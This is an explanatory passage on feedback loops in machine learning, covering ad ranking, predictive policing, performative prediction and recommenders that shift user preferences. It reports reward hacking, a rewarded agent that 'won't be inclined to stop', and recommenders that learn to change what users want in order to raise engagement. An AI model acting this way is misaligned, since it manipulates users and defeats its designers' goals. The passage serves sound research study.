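# Feedback loops in which an AI system reinforces its own objective

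## Ads ranked by clicks: the original example

A machine-learning system adjusts its own settings, using data, to raise or lower a number called its objective. The objective might be the clicks on an advertisement or the error of a forecast. It is usually a proxy for what the designer wants, such as usefulness, which is harder to measure. In many cases the system's own actions also change the number. A rise can then lead the system to act in ways that raise it further, and a small early error can grow until the number has little to do with what the designer wanted. This cycle is called a self-reinforcing loop. An early example came from web advertising.

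*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five research problems about accidents with AI systems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The paper lists six causes of reward hacking: goals the system can only partly observe, complexity, rewards that depend on abstract learned concepts, Goodhart's law, feedback loops, and reward machinery that the system can tamper with because both exist in the same world.

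"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of an ad placement algorithm that shows more popular ads in larger type. Larger type draws more clicks, which count as popularity, so the type grows again. An ad that had "a small transient burst of popularity" ends up permanently dominating the page. The designer meant to use clicks to measure how useful people find each ad, but the clicks now mostly reflect the size of the type.

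Amodei and colleagues call this a special case of Goodhart's law, the cause they list just before it. The law, which they take from economics, holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it strongly. A cleaning robot's use of bleach normally rises with the cleaning it does, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. With the ads, the correlation between clicks and usefulness breaks specifically because the objective has a "self-amplifying component". The ads fit the law a little loosely, since the robot has to find a trick, whereas the ad system only applies the same rule for type size week after week. The damage depends on how steeply type size rises with clicks.

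### When a lead grows and when it fades

Suppose that two ads are equally good, but in the first week, by luck, one gets 24 clicks and the other gets 20. The ratio of their clicks, m, is 1.2. The site then makes the first ad m^k times as prominent as the second, where k is how sharply the layout responds to past clicks. If clicks are proportional to prominence and the ads don't differ in any other way, the next week's ratio is m^k. The week after, the site raises that ratio to the power k again.

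| Week | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 2.52 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 3.99 |

The exponent is the loop strength, which is how much of a deviation in one round carries over to the next, measured by the logarithm of the ratio. If the exponent is below one, a chance deviation in the first week dies out. At exactly one, the deviation persists indefinitely, and above one it grows faster each week.

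Real ads differ in quality. Suppose one ad would draw q times as many clicks as the other at equal prominence. The next ratio is then q × m^k. With k below one, the ratio settles where m = q × m^k, which gives m = q^(1/(1−k)). For an ad that is 10 percent better (q = 1.1) and k = 0.5, the result is 1.21, so the measured lead is 21 percent, about twice the true one, even though the loop is stable. The measured ratio rises to 1.61 at k = 0.8 and 2.59 at k = 0.9. The better ad still comes out ahead, so the ranking is correct, but prices or budgets based on the size of the lead will be wrong.

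When k is above one, the same formula gives a tipping point, which is 0.83 for q = 1.1 and k = 1.5. If the better ad starts below that ratio, for example with 20 clicks to its rival's 25, its share shrinks every week and the worse ad takes over, so the loop even ranks the two ads in the wrong order.

These calculations leave out chance after the first week, but a more careful model behaves in much the same way. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) models a customer's chance of buying a product as proportional to its visibility times its quality times its market share raised to a power r. It proves that when r is below one and the ranking of the products is fixed, market shares converge to values proportional to (visibility × quality)^(1/(1−r)), whatever the early sales were. At r = 1, the product with the best combination of visibility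 and quality takes the whole market. When r is above one, a single product typically takes the whole market, and which one depends on early sales. This model counts all past sales, while the ad example uses only the last week, but the exponent and the threshold at one are the same.

People do behave somewhat like this. The same work starts from MusicLab, an experiment in which visitors could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some visitors saw download counts, with the most popular songs in the most visible places. The experimenters divided these visitors among eight separate "worlds" and showed them only the counts from their own world. The worlds diverged significantly, though all offered the same songs.

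A page has limited room, so the type on it cannot keep growing. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that this kind of saturation can stabilise a reinforcing loop. A strong loop between ads would therefore end in a fixed, lopsided page, and stability alone does not show that the page is good.

### How the loop closes

A system's choices can feed back into its objective in several ways, which need different fixes. Sometimes the choices determine what gets measured. If the site never shows a good ad, the ad collects no clicks, and the system cannot learn that it is good. Pagan and colleagues call this the "ML model feedback loop" and give the example of a hiring algorithm that learns about the skills of only the candidates the firm hired. The system lacks data about the unseen ad and the rejected candidate, but its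 choices have not changed either of them.

Large type, by contrast, produces clicks that the ad would not otherwise have had, so the choice of type size changes the outcome itself. Pagan and colleagues call this an "outcome feedback loop". Their example is a borrower whom a lender rates as risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasting that changes the outcome it forecasts is called performative prediction. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, because the system has shaped every one of them.

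It also matters whether training rewards the system for changing the outcome. The type-size rule responds to last week's clicks and does not enlarge an ad in order to get more clicks next month. A system that learned to maximise total clicks over many months would have an incentive to do so, or to change users' tastes instead, as a recommender of videos or news might. Pagan and colleagues' five types don't cover this incentive, because those types classify loops by the part of the decision process that a decision affects, and the incentive comes from the objective. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the five types after a review of 27 papers.

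### Remedies and their price

A designer who knew how much attention large type brings could correct for it by dividing each ad's clicks by its prominence. In the worked example, this recovers the true ratio q at any value of k. But the effect of prominence is hard to learn from records in which the site gave the most prominent places to the ads it ranked highest.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studies this problem using ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and Amodei and colleagues cite it for the type-size example. Bottou and colleagues describe three simultaneous loops. Users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or leave. Advertisers adjust their bids to their returns. The pages shown to users become training data for later click models.

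Bottou and colleagues' Bing data show how click rates can mislead about the effect of one ad on another. In a sample of pages, the second ad in the "mainline", the prominent part of the results page, had a click rate of 7.5 percent when the model rated the top ad highly and 6.2 percent when it did not, which suggests that a strong top ad helps the ad below it. But the difference reversed when they split the pages by the model's rating of the second ad. Where that rating was low, the second ad's click rate was 4.8 percent with a highly rated top ad and 5.1 percent without one. Where it was high, the rates were 15.6 and 18.1 percent. The most likely explanation is that people making commercial searches click more on every ad, and the model rates every ad higher for them.

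Randomisation changes which ads are shown in ways that don't depend on the system's predictions. Bottou and colleagues took the reserve, the minimum score an ad needs to appear in the mainline, and multiplied it on each page by a random number. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95 percent of them lay between 0.52 and 1.74. The team gathered 22 million result pages over five weeks. To estimate what would have happened under another setting, they weighted each page by the probability of its multiplier under that setting divided by its probability under the real one, so that pages more likely under the other setting counted for more. The same data can be used for many such "counterfactual" estimates. As a check, the team ran a separate share of traffic with reserves about 18 percent lower, and the measurements closely matched the estimates.

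Randomised pages carried slightly more mainline ads than normal ones, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly. The method's estimates become very uncertain outside the range that the random multipliers explored, and each additional setting that a team randomises requires more data. A more basic limit is that the method assumes users and advertisers do not react to the change, which Bottou and colleagues call the isolation assumption. It therefore handles the feedback loop through training data well, but leaves out the slower loops through the reactions of users and advertisers. For those loops, they proposed changing the system gradually enough that everyone stays adjusted to it, and estimating from the data how a small further change would shift the equilibrium. They worked this out for advertisers who bid rationally and said that the full analysis, including users, remained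 to be done.

They also tuned a "squashing exponent" on the estimated click probabilities. An exponent below one gives those estimates less influence on an ad's rank and gives the advertisers' bids more. They used it to allow for uncertain estimates, but when past clicks feed the estimates, it should also lower the loop strength, much as a smaller k does.

Amodei and colleagues outlined two further defences, without experiments. One is "reward pretraining", in which designers train the reward function before the system runs and then fix it. An ad site could fit a model of usefulness to human ratings and then stop updating it, so that a lucky week of clicks could not change the objective. The drawback is that the function can learn nothing more, which they warn may open other weaknesses. The ad site's model would not have been trained on next year's products, and it would still be only a proxy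 for usefulness.

"Variable indifference" is meant to remove a system's incentive to influence some things in the world while it optimises others. An ad system, for example, should pick ads that people will click without trying to change the people. Amodei and colleagues thought that a real solution would be useful throughout AI safety, but that it would be difficult to make sure the system was indifferent to the variables that matter. A system that is indifferent to a user's recorded browsing history could still have an incentive to change the user's tastes, which the history captures only in part.

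### Who notices, and how soon

None of this seemed urgent for the ad systems of 2016. Amodei and colleagues wrote that engineers can detect an obviously broken loop in testing, or replace it when results turn bad, at the cost of "a temporary loss of revenue". That is plausible for a loop with k = 1.5, which quadruples an imaginary advantage within weeks. But engineers would have no obvious reason to suspect a loop with k = 0.5, which produces a figure of 1.21 instead of 1.1.

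Loops can also run between components that no one thinks are connected. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) warn of "hidden feedback loops" in *Machine Learning*, a Google paper on maintaining machine learning systems that Amodei and colleagues also cite. Their example is closer to the type-size story than anything in the Bing experiments. One module predicts how often readers will click a news headline, and another, which sets the font size, starts to use that prediction as an input. Each works as intended, but together they might "gradually and endlessly increase the size of all headlines". Amodei and colleagues acknowledge more generally that reward hacking inside a larger system often goes undetected.

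Detection also requires someone to look. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five original problems with real failures. Reward hacking is not one of the three, so the cases don't directly test the claim about ads, but one of them suggests caution. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, US investigators found that managers had the means to review how the cars' operators behaved but rarely used them, and attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture". An advertising firm could likewise have a working monitor for runaway loops and never check it.

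Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in systems that have more complicated rewards and act over longer periods. One reason is that more rounds can pass before anyone intervenes. At k = 1.5, the lead of 1.2 to 1 in the table grows to about 107 to 1 after eight rounds. Another is that a rule that sets type size from past clicks has no incentive to resist correction, whereas Amodei and colleagues write that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

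## Predictions that change what they predict: loans and police patrols

A similar loop can form when a system is designed to minimize prediction error rather than maximize clicks. In the lending case above, the bank charges risky borrowers more, which makes them more likely to default. The next version of its model then learns from defaults that the first version helped to cause. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) open *Performative Prediction* with this example and build a general theory of forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict.

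Police patrols can produce a loop in a different way. A force that sends officers where its records show the most crime will record more crime there, because officers log the offences they come across. Recorded crime can rise this way even if the actual amount of crime stays the same.

### Patrols and the urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model the police case with an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for recorded crimes in one of two areas, A and B, which share one officer. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer visits the area that matches its colour. The probability that the officer finds a crime there equals the area's true crime rate. If the officer finds one, a new ball of the same colour is added to the urn. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

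Even when the two areas have identical crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws, so no one can tell from it that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

If the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the officer in the urn model eventually goes only to B, with probability one. The odds that the next new ball is red are the current odds multiplied by 10/11, so B's share tends to rise and nothing in the model counteracts this. The loop strength is exactly one, the borderline case in the ad example, where a small advantage is enough for one side to end up with everything.

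With rates this close, however, the drift is extremely slow. If patrols started evenly split and chance played no role, B's records would have to grow to about 31 billion times their starting number before B received 90 percent of the patrols. Until then, the starting records and luck matter more than the difference in crime.

The drift is faster when the system discards old records and the rates are further apart. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing per round. They started the urn with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in the two areas with the most records. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7 percent of the patrols, but its share rose towards 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

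Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that including these reports weakens the loop but does not remove it. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, their formula gives the first Oakland area about 60 percent of the patrols, not far above the correct figure. This result assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere and that patrols do not affect what residents report.

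Their correction is to draw a second ball after each discovered crime and add a new ball only if the two colours differ. If officers go to A 90 percent of the time, this discards about 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those in B. New balls then arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. On average, this is like dividing each area's discovered crimes by how often officers go there, much as an ad site could divide clicks by prominence.

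Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. In simulations of one year, the share of patrols PredPol sent to each area varied wildly from run to run. Filtering the records, without changing the program, made the shares fluctuate around the correct value.

The correction works only if patrols change the records of crime and not crime itself. Perdomo and colleagues allow that patrols may also deter crime. If they do, the records from a heavily patrolled area understate how much crime there would be without the police, and reweighting the records cannot recover that figure.

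Evidence from real police forces is thinner. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites a 2021 investigation that found PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A feedback loop could explain this, but so could biased records from before the program arrived. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses PredPol and a knife-crime model from West Midlands Police in England. It warns that the problem is worse for offences that officers discover themselves, for example through stop and search, and notes that there is little research on the accuracy of the maps such systems produce. The most direct recent illustration of a loop is again a simulation. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, patrols were spread less evenly after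 about a year than on the first day.

### Forecasts that come true and forecasts that defeat themselves

The bank's forecast is self-fulfilling, because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. Other forecasts are self-negating. In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a traffic service whose prediction of a clear road leads drivers to fill it.

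Predictions in hospitals can be self-negating or self-fulfilling, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A warning that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents it. The warning then looks wrong, although it was made to prevent the patient's return. A prediction that a patient will die can fulfil itself by leading doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

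Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. If both are numbers between 0 and 1, the graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

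### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues extend this idea to models that make a separate prediction for each person. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on that model. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. Retraining, by contrast, treats the data that the current model produced as fixed and finds the settings with the lowest loss on them. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data would leave it unchanged.

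Their simplest example is a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is +1 or −1. The model forecasts the chance of success as 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The actual chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the true link between the feature and the outcome, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome.

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the best θ would be 0.1 if the forecast had no effect. But using that model raises the link in the data to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, so retraining gives θ = 0.13. The next round gives 0.139, and θ eventually settles at μ/(1 − ε), or 0.143. The optimum, once the forecast's effect is included, is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

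| Model | θ | Forecast for X = +1 | Actual chance | Loss when deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The stable model's forecasts are correct, while the optimal model's are too extreme by 7.5 percentage points. The optimal model still has the lowest loss because its more extreme forecasts push the coin further from 50–50, which makes the tosses easier to predict.

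Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to a low loss "learning" and "steering". Moving from the stable model to the optimal one would raise the loss by 0.0115 if the data stayed the same, but the change in the data lowers it by 0.0161. A system whose objective is low loss can therefore do better by making people more predictable. This incentive matters especially for recommenders.

Retraining does not follow this incentive, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Starting from the optimum of 0.25, it moves to 0.175 and then back towards 0.143.

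### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a condition on three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model's settings. The measure is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one set of data into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change.
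- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. When the settings change by one unit, the new data can tilt the loss by at most εβ, and the curvature γ limits how far that tilt can move the minimum. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper limit on the loop strength. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9 percent of the initial distance. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the constant governing convergence also determines whether a system can give valid margins of error once retraining has settled.

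Without such a condition, retraining can alternate forever. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists in this case. A forecast of 0 produces outcomes of 1, so retraining raises the forecast to 1, which produces outcomes of 0, and the cycle repeats.

Cutoffs like this are common. A school might give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite earlier work that found a jump in graduation rates at such a cutoff in Wisconsin's public schools.

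Weak influence on the data does not guarantee that retraining will settle, either. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is a straight line with no curvature. A stable model exists at 0, but retraining from any other starting point alternates between 1 and −1, however small ε is.

When the loss has enough curvature, the settings of stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The gap therefore shrinks as the forecasts' influence weakens. In the coin example, the gap is 0.107.

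Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation of credit scoring. They trained a standard statistical classifier to predict default using 18,357 real records, about 45 percent of them from people who had defaulted. They assumed that applicants would respond to each new model by changing three of their ten recorded features to look safer: the share of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. A larger ε made these changes easier.

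Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. A slower method, which adjusts the model by one small step per round, also converged for small ε, even though none of the tested values met the theorem's condition for that method. The condition was therefore stricter than necessary in these tests. In a smaller version with two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one.

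This simulation covers applicants who game the score, not the bank that causes defaults by charging more. When applicants changed their features, it had no effect on who defaulted, and a formula generated their reactions.

### What happens when the influence is strong

The original theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is usually not convex in their settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) measures how the data change with a model's predictions instead of its settings. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is, but the proof requires a stricter limit on how the data can change.

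A stable model can be harder to find when predictions strongly influence the data. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once εβ/γ is even slightly above one, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding such an equilibrium. The difficulty remains even with a squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model.

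Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by using a mixture of models and picking one at random for each use. They show that the mixture becomes stable if it is made up of the successive models produced by any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. This holds however people respond to the predictions.

In the alternating example, a mixture of models is stable even though no single model is. If the forecaster retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones, the forecast hovers around 1/2, sometimes just above and sometimes just below. About half the outcomes are then 1, and no fixed forecast would do better on them than 1/2.

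Neither result describes what a stable model has learned. Hardt (2026) takes this up in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, which assumes that each outcome has a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. Suppose that a video's watch time is a × quality + b × predicted watch time, because the site promotes videos that it expects people to watch. If training also includes a penalty δ on large predictions, each round gives

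next prediction = (a × quality + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ).

When b is positive and below 1 + δ, the prediction converges to quality × a/(1 + δ − b). This ranks the videos correctly, though the scale may be wrong. A large enough penalty ensures convergence to the correct ranking for any positive b. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, the model's own influence is nine times the weight of quality, but retraining still converges to the true quality. Removing 90 percent of the initial error takes 22 rounds.

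This is more reassuring than the ad example, where a strong loop could let the worse ad win, but it depends on promotion helping every video equally. Hardt also analyses the case where b varies between videos, and then a worse video can rank above a better one. If a = 1 and there is no penalty, a video of quality 1 with b = 0.5 ends up with a prediction of 2, while a worse video of quality 0.8 with b = 0.7 ends up with 2.67.

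The data must also contain an independent signal. In the urn model, this signal comes from residents' reports, and it is missing if the urn contains only discovered crimes. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that too large a penalty can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

### Why a stable model can still do harm

Stability and optimality are defined by the model's loss, not by what happens to the people it makes predictions about. Suppose that success in the coin example means repaying a loan, and that half the applicants have X = −1. Without the model's influence, 40 percent of that half would repay. The stable model lowers this to 35.7 percent and the optimal model to 32.5 percent. The other half's repayment rate rises by the same amount, so the overall rate stays at 50 percent. A bank that checked the stable model's forecasts would find them correct for both halves.

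A stable model may even be uninformative. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that match the outcomes they produce, but that these predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose an event's probability always equals the published forecast. A forecast of 50 percent is then accurate as a probability but gives no indication of whether the event will happen, while a forecast of 100 percent always comes true.

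A medical model can harm patients and still predict accurately. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, and they die sooner. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model becomes better at telling them apart.

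Conversely, if a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients effectively, those patients do better, and the model's predictions may look less accurate. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. Their proof covers a simple setting with a single yes-or-no treatment, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

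Retraining may not repair the damage. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies an artificial-lung treatment to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may worsen without the treatment. If the treatment later improves enough to help them, the hospital will not notice.

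*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, much as Ensign and colleagues discard some discovered crimes. That leaves less data to learn from, and if no patient of a certain kind received a treatment, reweighting cannot show what the treatment would have done for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend directly testing the decision to use a model, by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers do not have it.

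## Recommenders that change what their users want

A recommender, which picks the next video, song or article for a user, learns from clicks much as the ad site does. Its choices can also change the user. Someone who sees cooking videos every evening may come to like cooking more. Training can reward this preference shift if users with the new tastes click more or are easier to predict, but the shift can also be an unrewarded side effect. Removing the reward would help only in the first case.

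### Drift as a side effect

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study the side effect with a model of a single user. Her interest in each item is positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it, and it can change each time the system shows her the item. They measure the total change in her interests as the square root of the sum of the squared changes for each item. Her interests are "weakly degenerate" if the total change is certain to exceed every limit eventually, even if it sometimes shrinks again. They are "strongly degenerate" if it grows without limit and stays large.

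In the simplest version, showing an item changes the interest in it from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. The loop strength is the size of 1 + k. If k is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/k, however often the item appears. If k is above 0, any deviation from that value grows exponentially. Randomness in how interests change does not prevent this. Jiang and colleagues prove that interests are weakly degenerate if they always have some chance of rising when above a threshold and some chance of falling when below it. Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps are limited in size and that the average push outwards does not fade at the extremes.

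An accurate model speeds up the drift because it keeps showing the same favourites. Suppose k = 0.05, b = 0, and the system shows 5 of 100 items per round. If it always shows the user's five favourites, her interest in each is 11.5 times as high after 50 rounds. A system that chose at random would show each item about 2.5 times, and her interest in each would grow by about 13 percent.

Jiang and colleagues' simulation also had 100 items, with five shown at a time. The user's interest in an item rose by a small step after each click and fell by the same step each time she ignored it. Within 5,000 rounds, every system except the random one had narrowed to five items. The user's interests drifted most slowly under random selection. They drifted faster under two "bandit" algorithms, which try items they have little data on, and faster still under a system given her exact interests. Surprisingly,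 adding a little random error to that last system's rankings sped up the drift, because the system found items that she could grow to like faster than her initial favourites. Larger errors slowed the drift.

Exploration cannot stop the drift in a fixed catalogue, because the system must show some items repeatedly. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, the system can limit how many times it shows each item. In the simulations, a growing catalogue stopped the drift for the random system and the bandits, but not for the systems with exact knowledge, which kept showing the same items.

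The remedy looks weaker when items resemble each other. The model treats items as independent, so a new cooking video counts as new only if users' taste for the old ones does not carry over to it. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, but a video site cannot keep adding categories as fast as it adds videos.

### When training rewards the shift

One system in that simulation ignored users' current interests and picked the items with the largest steps. It caused the fastest drift and, over the long run, collected the most clicks. A recommender that optimises long-run clicks therefore has an incentive to change what its users want.

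*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its readers want or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Either can raise its accuracy without making it better at predicting, much as a performatively optimal model lowers its loss by influencing what people do. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake in time.

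Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is "hidden". A myopic recommender, which optimises only the next response, should not learn to drive readers away, because doing so would improve its performance only later. But the incentive is still present, and changing the training method can reveal it.

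They built a small test of this. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Since the second number has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on it from 1 to about 1.25. If the first number normally has a variance of 1 as well, this adds about 0.25 to the learner's expected error now and removes 1 from it in the next round.

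Learners passed the test under ordinary training, because each update depended only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 soon has smaller errors, so the method copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the test, although the objective was the same and each learner's own updates still depended only on its current error.

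A second test used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round, so a myopic agent should defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead, especially with large populations and short intervals between comparisons of the learners, and even when it compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation appears alongside high rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, made a similar mistake without any population in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Setting an agent to maximize only its next reward therefore does not always make it myopic.

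A proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if one learner makes the next round easier, another gets the benefit. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some small populations.

The same team also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. The team ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, training 20 recommenders in each trial. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the readership and its interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The readership usually collapsed to a single type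 of reader within a few hundred steps.

The extra shift appeared only when accuracy was above 60 percent. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders respond to the incentive. Context swapping did not help here because the copies of the readership grew apart. A recommender that suited one copy no longer suited the next, so swapping mainly interfered with learning.

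### Estimating and penalising a shift

Long-horizon recommenders, which optimise the sum of many future responses, have an explicit incentive to change what their users want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating how such a system would shift its users' preferences before anyone deploys it.

Their method starts from logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. A neural network infers each user's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the team assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices and trains the network until its inferred preferences predict the recorded choices well. To test a new recommender, they let it pick items for a simulated user, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add that choice to the history and repeat.

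To decide which changes in a user's preferences are acceptable, "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" names a few "safe shifts" and treats large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good change. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another, called the "natural" shift, is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen items. The penalised system's objective gives equal weight to how much the user values the chosen items under her current preferences, under her initial ones, and under those she would have developed with a random recommender.

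Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The combined score is the sum of the three parts, apart from rounding.

| System | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
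| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent, to below that of even the ordinary myopic system. The penalized system had the highest combined score partly because it was trained on exactly that score.

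A real platform would have to rely on the network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues trained both long-horizon systems on simulated choices from the network, the penalised one still had a much higher true combined score, 15.52 against 3.36. But the network estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than twice its true value. Such an estimate could rank two recommenders correctly and still make the worse one seem acceptable.

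Both teams built the incentive into their simulations. The simulated readers in Krueger and colleagues' study shift "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable in some regions of preference space, so that a recommender would benefit from moving them there. The results show that a recommender can learn to exploit such an incentive when it exists, but they don't show how strong the incentive is on a real platform.

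### Experiments on real users

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States. In three of them, participants saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations taken from YouTube. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video for one group, and two of the four did for the other. Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average.

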